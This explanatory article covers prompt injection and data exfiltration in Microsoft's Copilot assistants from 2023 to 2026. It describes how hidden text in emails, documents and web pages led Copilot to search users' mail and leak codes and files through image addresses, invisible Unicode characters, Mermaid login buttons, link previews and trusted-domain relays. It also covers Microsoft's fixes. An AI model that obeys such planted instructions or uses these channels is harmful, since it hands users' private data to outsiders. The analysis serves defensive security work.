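# Closing exfiltration channels versus fixing prompt injection in Microsoft's Copilot patches

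## How a Copilot data leak works and where a fix can interrupt it

Microsoft Copilot is a family of assistants that run on large language models. When a user asks a question, the assistant gathers relevant material, such as web pages, emails and files, and the model writes an answer. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider who gets text into that material can make the assistant give away the user's private data. In this technique, called *prompt injection*, the model follows the outsider's text as if it were an instruction from the user. The injection is *indirect* when the text is in content the model reads, such as an email. Microsoft's visible fixes have mostly blocked the routes by which data left or planted text came in, but the model remains prone to following such text. The cases from 2023 to 2026 all raise the question of whether a vendor can secure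 such a product with patches of this kind.

### What each Copilot can read

The consumer Copilot, the older of the two products here, began as Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in early 2023. It was renamed Microsoft Copilot that November, as Microsoft (2023) noted in an update to *Announcing Microsoft Copilot, your everyday AI companion*. At first it could read little private data. According to the July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, it could use public web pages in Bing's index but not emails or OneDrive documents. An attacker could therefore steal little beyond what the user had shared in the conversation.

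Connectors, optional links to a user's other accounts, changed that. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced them in October 2025 for Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows. By July 2026, Microsoft listed OneDrive, Outlook.com, Gmail, and Google Drive, Calendar and Contacts among the services a user could connect.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product for organisations, is designed to read private data. According to Microsoft's description of its architecture, it draws on the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in employee has permission to open. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* describes a switch called Work IQ, which controls this access and is on by default for people with the paid licence. *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive,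 Satya Nadella, put the number of paid seats above 30 million.

The merger in Herrera's title began in August 2026, and the Microsoft 365 app is to become the "Microsoft Copilot" app. Microsoft says work and personal accounts stay separate inside it and no data flows between them. The old division is still the useful one for understanding past leaks, because it determined what an attacker could reach.

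### One email, four steps

In an invented example, Maria works in an accounts department and uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider has her password for a payroll service, but he also needs the six-digit code that the service emails her at every login. He starts a login, which sends a fresh code to her inbox. He also sends her an email containing instructions for Copilot that she is unlikely to notice. A minute later, she asks Copilot to summarise the morning's mail.

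1. *Outside text enters.* Copilot collects the morning's emails, the outsider's among them, and adds their text to Maria's question. The email is the *entry point*, the place where the outsider's text reaches the model.
2. *The model obeys it.* Besides writing a summary, the model sets about what the email asks for, which is to find a login code and put it into the address of a picture.
3. *The assistant reads private data.* The code is in another message in the same inbox. Maria may open that message, so Copilot may too.
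4. *The data leaves.* The answer on Maria's screen includes a picture whose address points to the outsider's server and contains the six digits. Her browser asks that server for the picture, and the outsider now has the code.

The middle steps don't always come in this order. Microsoft 365 Copilot first gathers its material, a stage Microsoft calls *grounding*, and then sends all of it to the model. The code and the planted instructions may therefore arrive together, in which case the model doesn't need to look anything up.

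Maria only asked an ordinary question and didn't click on anything, so this is a *zero-click* attack. An attack that requires the victim to click a link is a *one-click* attack.

### Why the model obeys an email

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains the second step. Developers train these models to follow instructions that arrive as ordinary text at the time of use. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the application joins the page's text to the user's request and gives the model the result. If the page contains something that reads like an instruction, the model may treat it as one. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything is joined into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and that models can't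 reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and the comparison is useful mainly because of how the two differ. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Careless websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed directly into a command, so a visitor could add commands of his own. Programmers fixed this with the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database never treats that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a language model has no equivalent of the blank. Inside the model there is no division between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'".

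Microsoft tries to mark the boundary with a technique called Spotlighting, which surrounds outside text with special symbols, inserts a symbol between the words, or encodes the whole text, and then tells the model not to obey the marked text. This helps, but the marks and the warning are also text in the same stream, so they work only if the model follows them. Microsoft therefore classes Spotlighting as a *probabilistic* defence, one that lowers the chance of a successful attack. A *deterministic* defence blocks a defined action every time, whatever the model does.

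### How an address carries a secret out

A web address contains a server's name, followed by text that specifies what the browser is requesting. That text can be almost anything. A shop might put a product number there, and the outsider in Maria's case puts her code there. The server only needs to receive the request, even if no picture exists at the address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses that browsers request, and the outsider reads the code in his own log.

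The model only writes text, and the chat window is what contacts the outsider. Chat assistants commonly write in *Markdown*, a notation in which a few punctuation marks stand for bold type, links or pictures, and the application turns this into a formatted page. A picture in Markdown is just a short label and an address. Web pages also hold only the addresses of their pictures, so a browser has to request each picture to display the page. It does so without asking the user, since nobody wants to approve every picture.

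An *exfiltration channel* is any route by which data the assistant has read can reach an outsider, and the picture is the most convenient one. A link with the code in its address also works if Maria clicks it. Some chat programs automatically fetch a linked page to show a summary of it, a feature called *link preview* or unfurling, and Willison (2024) warned that this fetch delivers the data without a click. An assistant that can use tools may also be able to write the secret somewhere public.

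Microsoft also describes a route that leaks only one bit at a time, which works if an outsider can observe whether the assistant used a certain tool. Maria's six-digit code has a million possible values, slightly fewer than 2 to the power of 20, so twenty such signals would be enough to convey it.

The *Content Security Policy* (CSP) is a strong standard defence against leaks through pictures. A web page uses it to give the browser an *allowlist* of domains from which images and other content may be loaded, and the browser refuses all others. If the outsider's domain isn't on the list, Maria's browser never sends the request. The defence is deterministic because the browser enforces the rule regardless of what the model writes.

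However, the CSP checks only the domain a request goes to. If an allowed domain hosts a service that fetches any address it receives, the browser can contact that service, which then contacts the outsider's server and passes the code along. A service that can be misused this way is a *trusted-domain relay*. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, recounts how EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past the CSP through an address on a Microsoft Teams domain. Large companies run many services on their own domains, and a broad allowlist permits requests to all of them.

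### Three kinds of fix

*Closing a channel* means stopping data from leaving by a particular route. In Maria's case, Microsoft could block pictures from unknown domains. Copilot would still read the email, and the model would still obey it and write the picture address containing the code, but the picture would not load and the code would not leave. Microsoft made this kind of fix to Bing Chat in May 2023, adding a content security policy (CSP) that generally stopped images from loading, according to the Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* by Johann Rehberger, who had reported the flaw. Requiring the user to approve an action also closes a channel. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the user has to send it.

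*Closing an entry point* means stopping outside text from reaching the model by a particular route. Copilot could leave mail from strangers out of its summaries, which would protect Maria's code but make the summaries much less useful. Closing other entry points sacrifices less. Some assistants accept a prompt inside a web address, so clicking a link starts a conversation with words someone else chose. Microsoft found 31 companies using this in "Summarize with AI" buttons, with more than 50 hidden prompts telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. A vendor can close this entry point by no longer accepting prompts from web addresses, but outside text can still reach the model through email.

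*Fixing injection* would mean that the model no longer treats an outsider's text as an instruction, whatever its wording and wherever it arrives. Maria's assistant would read the planted email, summarise it as a slightly strange message, and carry on. Microsoft's 2025 account of its defences includes no deterministic way to achieve this in Copilot, and describes even reliable detection of indirect injection as an open research problem. In separate guidance, Microsoft advises organisations to assume that such injection is inevitable.

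Microsoft instead uses measures that make an injection less likely to succeed. These include spotlighting and the *injection classifier*, a filter that tries to recognise planted instructions before the model acts on them. Microsoft calls its own the XPIA classifier. Both measures target the injection itself, but even a better filter would be a mitigation rather than a fix in the sense used here. Willison criticises products that advertise a 95% catch rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an outsider who sent fourteen emails would have a better than even chance that at least one would succeed.

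Defenders can also intervene at the remaining step, the reading of private data, though patches seldom touch it. Customers can keep labelled files away from Copilot, switch off Work IQ or leave a connector unconnected. Ordinary permissions would not have helped Maria, because Copilot acts with her rights even when someone else is directing it, and she is entitled to read her own login code.

Microsoft says it designs its systems so that a successful injection should do no harm, rather than relying on blocking every one. It compares this to the protections that keep memory errors in ordinary software from becoming usable attacks. The comparison is only partly fair, because a programmer who finds a memory error can also correct it.

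Likewise, Microsoft's rules for classifying bugs count an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaking data. By that definition, closing the channel in Maria's case fully fixes the vulnerability, even though the model would still follow the same email. Microsoft says it also protects against variants of each reported flaw, a claim that can be checked against what researchers found next.

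### The lethal trifecta

Willison's 2025 essay explains why a fix can work even if the model still follows injected instructions. He argues that an assistant is open to this kind of theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, which he calls the *lethal trifecta*. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. In Maria's case, without the code there is nothing to steal, without the outsider's email there is no instruction to steal it, and without a way out the code stays in her window.

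Willison takes for granted that a model will follow instructions like those in the email and doesn't list this as an element, so the trifecta is in effect a guide to building safely around a model that will obey anyone. The guidance is sound but demanding, because an element has to be removed completely, and Willison describes the possible routes for the third as almost limitless. They include any tool that can request a web address and any link the user might click. He also observes that vendors usually respond to a report by blocking the particular route it describes. In Maria's case, blocking images from unapproved domains would stop the attack described above, but not one that used a link or a relay on an approved domain.

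## Bing Chat in 2023: images that carried data out

In early 2023 Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read the web page a user had open, with the user's permission. Anyone who could put text on a web page could therefore put it in front of the model. The security researcher Kai Greshake and his co-authors demonstrated this with a page containing instructions in letters of size zero, which Bing Chat could read but a person couldn't see. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* linked to the demonstration on 1 March. The hidden text turned the chatbot into a con artist that sought out the user's personal information and sent it to the attacker. The attack worked if the user used Bing Chat while the page was open, even without asking about the page.

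Greshake's page lists one countermeasure by Microsoft, which stopped Bing Chat from reading anything on GitHub Pages, the service that hosts Greshake's site. This closed only a narrow entry point, because an attacker could put the same text on any other host. On 8 April Johann Rehberger reported a second attack to Microsoft. It took what Bing Chat had already read and sent it out in the address of an image, so it didn't depend on winning the user's trust.

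### The image attack

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* gives Rehberger's own account. His test page contained a password and, in a separate box, instructions for the chatbot. The box represented content an outsider could plausibly add to someone else's page, such as a comment or an advertisement.

When Rehberger opened the page and started chatting, the model immediately followed the instructions and wrote that the injection had succeeded. Two turns later, it wrote the Markdown for an image on his server. The image's address contained a summary of the page and the conversation, along with the password, all encoded to fit in a web address. When the browser requested the image, it sent this text to the server, and Rehberger decoded it. There was no picture at that address, so the chat window showed only the image's short label.

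He added the delay to show how much control an attacker had. It worked because of how chatbots handle memory, which he described in a talk that December at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to the transcript from CCC (2024), the model itself retains nothing between turns, and the application simulates memory by resending the earlier conversation with every new question. Bing Chat also had the entire web page in its context, the text that the model works from. The planted instructions were therefore still in the context two turns later, and an attacker who waited could also collect whatever the user typed in the meantime.

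An attentive user might have noticed the image's address. Rehberger told a questioner at the talk that some chatbots display the address piece by piece as the model writes it, before the image replaces it. Others show the whole answer at once, so the user never sees the address.

The attacker could take only the conversation and the contents of the open page, but that page could contain private information. On a customer-support page, for example, a stranger may be able to post a message but not read everything the employee sees. If the employee had Bing Chat open, the message could make it send the rest of the page to the stranger.

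### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June, 68 days after his report, that it had implemented a fix. A later post on his site dates the change to May, so the fix may have been in place for some weeks before he heard of it. He reran his old tests and they no longer worked.

He attributed this at least partly to a new Content Security Policy. The policy still let the chat page load images from four of Bing's own hosts (th.bing.com, www.bing.com, edgeservices.bing.com and r.bing.com), because Bing Chat needed images from trusted domains to show, for example, the pictures it created on request. The browser would now refuse images from any other host, including Rehberger's server.

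Rehberger said that he didn't know the full details and that Microsoft might have done more. This was a *server-side fix*, a change that a vendor makes on its own servers and that customers don't install and can't inspect. A CSP is a partial exception, because the server must send it to every browser, where anyone can read it. Rehberger could therefore see the policy but not any other changes on the server.

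His retest is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Bing Chat seemed to have put his test domain on what he called a "dirty list". He expected to have to move his test cases elsewhere, and some of the old tests might have failed for that reason alone. Embrace The Red also doesn't say whether the model still obeyed the planted text during the retest, or whether he looked for a way to misuse the four allowed hosts. The main evidence for the fix is the policy itself, which blocks every host except those four.

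Microsoft acted sooner than OpenAI on the same flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, OpenAI first received a report of the image leak in ChatGPT on 9 April 2023 and answered "won't fix". Within days another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, published this kind of attack on ChatGPT. Willison (2023) described it on 14 April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* and later added that OpenAI had begun to mitigate the problem in December.

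Rehberger's later paper *Trust No AI* (2024) lists eleven products in which he found and reported the same leak, including Anthropic's Claude, several Google services and two more Microsoft products, Azure AI and GitHub Copilot Chat. He describes the Azure case, which Microsoft fixed separately, in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. A company can have the same hole in several products partly because a content security policy covers only the page it arrives with, as W3C's web standard *Content Security Policy Level 2* (2016) explains. The policy on Bing Chat's page therefore did not protect chatbots on other pages.

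### "Fixed", with no cure for injection

By November 2023, Rehberger considered the Bing Chat case closed. In *New Important Instructions*, the slides for his December talk, Rehberger (2023) marked Bing Chat "fixed" and listed a CSP among the defences, noting that it can mitigate leaks through Markdown images. On the same slide, he wrote that prompt injection had "no discrete deterministic solution" and that there might never be one.

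Rehberger was blunter on stage. According to the CCC transcript, he said "There is no solution to this prompt injection problem at the moment" and added that a solution seemed impossible "to some degree". Filters and second models that check the first could reduce the risk, but he didn't regard them as real security. He had worked on databases at Microsoft, and he drew the same contrast with SQL injection that the NCSC would draw two years later.

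He used "fixed" to mean only that the leak he had reported no longer worked. In another of his demonstrations, a web page made Bing Chat announce that it had taken over the chat and threaten to delete files unless the user paid in Bitcoin. Restricting where images can come from does not stop this attack, which needs no exfiltration channel because all the harm is in what the user reads.

Rehberger therefore advised developers to treat whatever a model writes as untrusted, since an attacker may have shaped it, and to check it before the application displays it or acts on it. He also advised having a person confirm consequential actions, such as sending an email, before the assistant takes them. Both measures assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

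### Why the allowlist is strong

For leaks through images, Microsoft's choice was a good one, because a CSP is a deterministic defence.

*The Framing Gap* (2026), a paper on data theft from assistants that use tools, attributes the advantage to what each defence has to recognise. A filter that reads outgoing text has to recognise the secret, and an attacker can defeat it by having the model encode the secret first. An allowlist checks only the destination, so changing the secret's wording or encoding doesn't help the attacker. In Rehberger's attack, the model had encoded the password, so a filter searching image addresses for the password as it appeared on the page would have missed it. The CSP would have blocked the request without needing to decode it.

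An allowlist also stays effective longer than a list of known malicious domains. The "dirty list" might have stopped Rehberger's domain, but an attacker can register another in minutes. The CSP would block the new domain too, because it isn't on the allowlist.

*The Framing Gap* adds that such a list makes an assistant less useful when it has to reach many destinations. A short list was enough for Bing Chat because it could load its own pictures from Bing, but it would not be enough for an assistant that had to load pictures directly from any site on the web.

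### What the allowlist takes for granted

The list is weak because it allows images from anywhere on the hosts it names. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) specifies that an entry consisting of a host name matches any resource on that host. A developer can write a narrower entry that names a particular file, but Rehberger's account gives only the four host names. If those were the complete entries, the browser would accept an image address at any service on www.bing.com, including services unrelated to chat images.

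Allowing requests to approved hosts is safe only if no service on those hosts lets an outsider learn what a request contained. Services that let outsiders run their own programs on the host break this rule, as do trusted-domain relays, which fetch any address they receive.

Rehberger found the first kind at Google within months of the Bing fix. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes his attack on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had just gained access to users' documents and email. Bard already had a CSP, which blocked his first attempt to load an outside image. But the policy allowed every host under google.com, including one that runs Apps Script, a service for small programs that run when someone requests their URL. Rehberger wrote a program that copied any data in the requested URL into his own Google document. Bard's image then pointed to that program, and the browser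 allowed the request because it went to a google.com host.

He reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. Google had not changed the policy and images still loaded, so he guessed that it had added a filter to keep data out of image addresses. If he was right, Google was relying on a defence that works only when it recognises what it is meant to block.

Microsoft's list of four named hosts was much tighter than Google's, and Rehberger noted that the Bing attack had needed no such bypass because there had been no policy to get around. Microsoft still had to keep those hosts free of relays and any service like Apps Script. A relay is harder to guard against than an ordinary redirect, in which the allowed host sends the browser to another address and the browser can check the new host against the list before making the request. With a relay, the allowed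 host's own server makes the second request, so the browser can't check or block it.

W3C warns in its Level 3 document that a CSP is "not intended as a first line of defense" against injected content. It recommends that developers carefully check input and encode output, and use the policy to limit the damage if an injection gets through. Prompt injection makes input checking less effective, because no check on a web page's text can reliably make it harmless to a model. Developers can still clean up the model's output before the browser displays it, as Rehberger advised. If they don't, they depend on the policy alone.

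By 2024, there was evidence that trusting all of www.bing.com was risky. In his talk *Piloting Edge Copilot*, Jun Kokatsu, a former member of Edge's security team, examined the Copilot in the browser's sidebar, Bing Chat's successor. He found the page that displayed Copilot, on edgeservices.bing.com, well defended, so he turned to www.bing.com, where he found a flaw that let an attacker run their own code. Edge gave that host special privileges, so the code could open another website and send Copilot a prompt. Copilot then added the website's text to the chat history, where the attacker's code could access it. The attack shows how much unrelated code a single trusted hostname can cover, though it didn't use an image and doesn't prove that the 2023 list could be bypassed.

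Image loading again became a way to send data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The EchoLeak attack of 2025 used a Microsoft Teams address. *SearchLeak* (2026), a report by the security company Varonis, describes a later route through an image-search feature on www.bing.com.

The image restriction worked in the sidebar Copilot of 2024. Kokatsu had found that any website could embed the Copilot page and submit a prompt on the user's behalf, and he used this to make Copilot recall the user's past conversations. The CSP blocked him from sending them out through an image, so he had Copilot write them into the address of a link. Copilot didn't display the most common form of link but did display others, and one click by the user sent the data. Even a model that ignored every instruction on a web page could have been vulnerable, because the prompt appeared to come from the user.

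## Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024 and 2025: data hidden in links the user clicks

Rehberger also used links when he attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2024. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, he explains that he had ruled out images because Microsoft had fixed the image leak in Bing Chat the year before. The image restriction doesn't apply to links, because clicking one takes the browser to another site.

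In 2025 a second researcher, Adam Logue, extracted emails from the same product through a link that looked like a login button. Microsoft stopped both attacks, and the only change visible from outside the company in either case was that Copilot no longer offered certain links.

### A search the user never asked for

Rehberger's attack begins when the attacker emails the victim or shares a document with them. The text contains instructions for Copilot, which the attacker can hide from human readers, for example by making the letters white. When the victim asks Copilot for a summary, it follows the instructions. This part didn't surprise Rehberger, who had already shown that a Word document could turn Copilot into a scammer posing as Microsoft's security software.

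He was surprised that the planted text could also make Copilot search for more data. In his demonstration, Copilot read an email and then, without asking the user, searched for login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service. He calls this *automatic tool invocation*, where a tool is any function the model can call, such as a search of the user's mail.

The search greatly increased what one attack could take. With Bing Chat, an attacker had to hope that the open page held something valuable. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, Rehberger could name what he wanted, and Copilot would search the user's emails and documents for it.

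Copilot then wrote what it had found, in invisible characters, into the address of a link to Rehberger's server and invited the user to click for details. The user saw a short, harmless-looking address. One click sent the hidden text to the server, where Rehberger decoded it. He obtained sales figures and login codes this way.

An attacker could also write instructions that take effect only when a particular person uses Copilot to read them. For example, an email to a whole department might affect Copilot's answer only when the finance director asked for a summary. A colleague who tried the same email in Copilot would get an ordinary answer.

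### How invisible letters work

Computers store every character as a number. ASCII, an old standard for English letters, digits and punctuation, gives the letter *c* the number 99. Unicode, the modern standard for all the world's scripts, keeps those numbers and adds a set of *tag characters* that mirrors ASCII. Each tag character's number is exactly 917,504 higher than that of its ordinary counterpart. Many programs display nothing for a tag character but keep it when someone copies or sends the text. Hiding text this way is called *ASCII smuggling*. The word "cat" becomes:

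| Letter | Ordinary number | Number of the invisible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| c | 99 | 917,603 |
| a | 97 | 917,601 |
| t | 116 | 917,620 |

To read the word, the recipient subtracts 917,504 from each number. If these three characters followed the address example.com/, a person would see only "example.com/", but the server would receive all three. The conversion is simple enough for a language model to learn from a single example, and Rehberger's email included one.

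Software can remove tag characters with little disruption, since little uses them apart from a few flag emoji, such as those of England, Scotland and Wales. But the model can also write the same word in ordinary letters and digits, which a filter can't delete without breaking most web addresses. In hexadecimal, a notation that programmers use for numbers, the word is 636174. In Base64, another common encoding, it is Y2F0. Moving each letter one place along the alphabet gives "dbu". A link ending in 636174 looks much like a link to an order or a news article, and few users would stop to decode it.

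The attacker may not need to encode the data, because a link often shows only a few words and hides its address. The invisible characters made Rehberger's attack harder to notice, but the link would have carried the data out without them.

### Seven months to publication

On 17 January 2024, Rehberger at first reported only the invisible characters. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles such reports, closed the case the next day as low severity. He replied that the trick would be more severe as part of a longer attack, but got no answer.

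On 10 February Rehberger sent MSRC the longer attack, including stolen sales data, and three days later Microsoft opened an internal case. In March he added the theft of the Slack codes. He wanted to present the attack at a conference in April, but Microsoft asked for time until the end of May and he left it out of his talk. In mid-May the company was still working on what it called a comprehensive fix. By 2 July the attack had stopped working. On 24 August, 220 days after his first report, he published it in a talk at HITCON, a hacker conference in Taiwan.

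Microsoft's first decision is defensible given only the report it had, because neither invisible characters nor a clickable link can be used to steal data on its own, and an automatic search of the user's own mail is a selling point. The harm came from combining the three under an outsider's direction. A vendor that judges each report separately can therefore dismiss one part of an attack that becomes serious a few weeks later, as happened here.

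### What Microsoft changed, and what it kept to itself

Rehberger had recommended that Copilot not interpret or display tag characters. Ideally, he said, it would not display clickable links either, since attackers can use them for phishing as well as data theft. He also recommended that Copilot not call tools automatically while prompt injection has no fix, because an attacker can use the tools to fetch sensitive material and probably to take actions too.

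He couldn't tell which of these Microsoft had adopted. The exploits he had sent in January and February no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped rendering links a few months before he published. He asked MSRC to share details of the fix so other companies could learn from it, but got no reply. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), an entry in an online AI incident monitor, also lists the flaw as patched and the details as undisclosed. Its summary is machine-written and names Rehberger among the researchers, so it adds little independent confirmation.

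The missing links are the best clue to what Microsoft changed, and they suggest that it closed the exfiltration channel. Microsoft may also have removed the invisible characters or tightened its filters, but Rehberger's tests couldn't distinguish the effects of those changes from the effect of losing the links. He added that prompt injection was "of course, still possible".

Automatic searches also still worked in some form in 2025, because Logue's attack that year depended on one, as did an attack that Rehberger reported that October and describes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. In his demonstration, a user working on a planted Word document typed only "hi there", and Copilot searched for and found an email containing a code. If Microsoft restricted such searches in 2024, the restriction didn't cover these cases.

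One reason to keep searches automatic is that people use Copilot largely to find things in their mail and files, and few would want to approve every search. But a narrower rule is possible. Microsoft 365 Copilot can now save facts about a user for later conversations, and Rehberger suggests that it should do so automatically only when the user's own message clearly shows that intent. The same rule for searches would have stopped his 2024 attack, because a user who asks for the main points of one document hasn't asked Copilot to search for a Slack code.

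It would be harder to apply to a vague request such as "help me prepare for tomorrow". If the model interprets the request, planted text can influence that interpretation too.

### A login button drawn by Copilot

Logue's attack used Mermaid, a notation for describing diagrams in text. A program draws the diagram from a few lines that list its boxes and the arrows between them, so a language model can produce a flowchart just by writing text. The text can also set a box's colours and shape and attach a link to it, which lets the box pass for a button.

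BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025) describes the attack. The victim receives an Excel workbook and asks Copilot to summarise it. The first sheet holds plausible financial figures and instructions in white text that send Copilot to a second sheet. White text there changes the task step by step until Copilot fetches the user's recent emails instead of summarising the workbook. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* adds that Logue drew on Microsoft's research into detecting when a model strays from its task.

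Copilot then listed the contents of the emails and converted the list to hexadecimal, the encoding that turns "cat" into 636174. Mermaid limits the length of a line, so Copilot broke the string into short pieces, as instructed. It put the whole string into the address of a link and attached the link to a box styled as a login button with a padlock. The user saw a message above the button that the document was sensitive and required a login.

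A click sent the emails to Logue's server. The diagram then turned into a small window inside the chat that displayed the server's response. Logue sent back a picture of the real screen that Microsoft 365 shows while redirecting a user to log in. The window disappeared after several seconds, which may have removed the evidence of the theft.

A one-click attack depends on persuading the user to click, and Logue's gave users a much better reason than Rehberger's did. Rehberger's link offered further details, which a user could ignore, but Logue's victim couldn't get the summary without pressing the login button. Office workers see login requests all the time, and this one appeared inside Copilot, a Microsoft product, where users are less likely to suspect a stranger than in an email.

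Logue reported the attack on 15 August 2025, after talking to MSRC staff at the hacker conference DEF CON. Microsoft had trouble reproducing it, so he sent videos. The company confirmed the flaw on 8 September and fixed it by 26 September. Copilot still draws Mermaid diagrams, but Microsoft removed the clickable links from them. Microsoft paid Logue no bounty because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the scope of its programme at the time.

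This fix is deterministic and works well for the route it covers. A box without a link sends nothing, however convincing it looks and however the model has encoded the emails. Users also lose little, because few need to click on a flowchart. But the fix doesn't affect the hidden text in the workbook or Copilot's search of the mailbox, and an attacker who found another way to display a link could use both again.

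Logue himself had found such a way. If Copilot had stopped rendering links in its answers by mid-2024, as Rehberger observed, that change either didn't last or didn't extend to links in diagrams. The second seems more likely, because a separate program draws the diagram from the model's text and can create its own links. Each new display feature that works this way therefore needs its own check.

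Mermaid was also a known risk. Someone had already used it to take data out of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Logue noted the similarity. In Cursor the diagram loaded an image from an outside server, so the attack needed no click. Microsoft lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, which fairly describes its fix for Logue's diagrams. The value of such a defence depends largely on how soon a company checks its own products for methods already used against others. Microsoft removed the links only after Logue had shown the attack on Copilot itself.

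### When a link needs no click

Rehberger's and Logue's attacks both required the user to click a link. A link preview can remove that requirement because the messaging app fetches the linked page automatically. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this fetch is the same type of network request as a click.

Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* describes an attack on a chatbot in Slack. A user asks the bot about a web page that contains planted instructions. The bot replies with a link whose address includes something from earlier in the conversation. Slack fetches the link to build a preview, which sends that text to the attacker's server, possibly before the user has finished reading the reply. The attacker reads the text in the server's log, which lists Slack's link-fetching program as the visitor.

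Unlike with an ordinary link, users can't protect themselves here by avoiding strange links, and a Content Security Policy in their browser doesn't help either, because Slack's servers make the request. If the attacker also hides the data in invisible characters, the message may look normal even to someone who checks it later.

Yet developers can easily close the channel by turning off Slack's previews for each message an app posts, with one setting for links and another for media. The link then leaks data only if the user clicks it. But Slack previews links by default, so developers have to know about the risk and turn previews off.

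Anthropic once published a program that lets an AI agent read and post in Slack and that left previews on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the resulting leak and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Rehberger rated it 7.5. In Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, he proposes a patch that switches off the same two settings. Anthropic had already stopped supporting the program, so anyone still using it would have had to make the change themselves.

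PromptArmor, a security company, says that messaging apps should let developers control link previews, preferably for each chat or channel, and that agent developers should use this control. Microsoft fills both roles because it makes Teams and Copilot.

### Has Microsoft changed its previews?

PromptArmor tested the problem in 2026 through a public website. Visitors had their AI agents write a link to the site in a messaging app, and the site showed whether a preview request had arrived and what data it contained. Visitors could report which agent and app they had used, including combinations that made no preview request. One combination that leaked data by default was Telegram with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run themselves and reach through messaging apps. OpenClaw users can turn previews off with one line in a settings file.

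Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Teams with Copilot Studio among the affected platforms. Copilot Studio is a Microsoft tool that organisations use to build their own agents, so it is related to Microsoft 365 Copilot but is not the same product.

Intelligibberish's unsigned article *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click* says this pairing accounted for the largest share of the vulnerable requests. That is weak evidence of how risky the pairing is, because visitors chose what to test and the large share may only mean that many of them had Teams. The ranking does suggest that Teams was fetching links written by agents.

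There appears to be no public record of Microsoft changing link previews in any Copilot product, and PromptArmor mentions no such fix. Microsoft could have made one without announcing it. It never explained what it did about links in 2024, and Rehberger learned of that change only because his attack stopped working.

Microsoft did fix a data leak in Copilot's *HTML preview*, which displays web pages written by Copilot inside the chat and is separate from the similarly named feature that fetches linked pages. Rehberger reported the leak on 16 October 2025, less than three weeks after the Mermaid fix. The preview removed ordinary images from the page, but the page's style sheet, which sets its appearance, could still request a font from an outside server and include the data in the font's address.

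The planted text could make Copilot open the preview, so the user didn't have to. Microsoft resolved the case on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the report.

A Content Security Policy can restrict fonts as well as images, so it should have blocked this one. But the policy varied with the Microsoft site hosting Copilot, and Rehberger found that the lists of permitted domains were long and loosely managed. Some contained what looked like individual employees' user names. The rules were even looser for fonts than for images, and he could load a font from his own server in many applications that include Copilot. Bing Chat's list in 2023 was far stricter, with four named hosts.

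Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent that carries out longer tasks, is a closer parallel to link previews. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that it doesn't ask when the recipient is the user, and that users can't change this. Messages to oneself can still leak data, because Teams and Outlook can load outside images when the user opens a message.

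In PromptArmor's test, the user had added a *skill*, a file of instructions for Cowork, that contained a few planted lines. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork collected download links for the user's files and sent the user a Teams message with images whose addresses contained those links. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker. Anyone with such a link can download the file without logging in. The attack succeeded in all five trials, a small sample, and didn't depend on how the user worded the request.

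PromptArmor compared the attack with link previews and published it as a risk in the product's design, not as a bug for Microsoft to patch. It mainly advises customers to limit what each user can open. Administrators can also block downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but then people can't open the affected files in Word or Excel.

Cowork's message and the Slack bot's link share a weakness. A different program handles the output after the assistant writes it, so restrictions on Copilot's own chat window don't apply there. One of the 2026 ReLeak attacks also used a link outside the chat, in a saved file, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

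## EchoLeak in 2025: an email that needed no click

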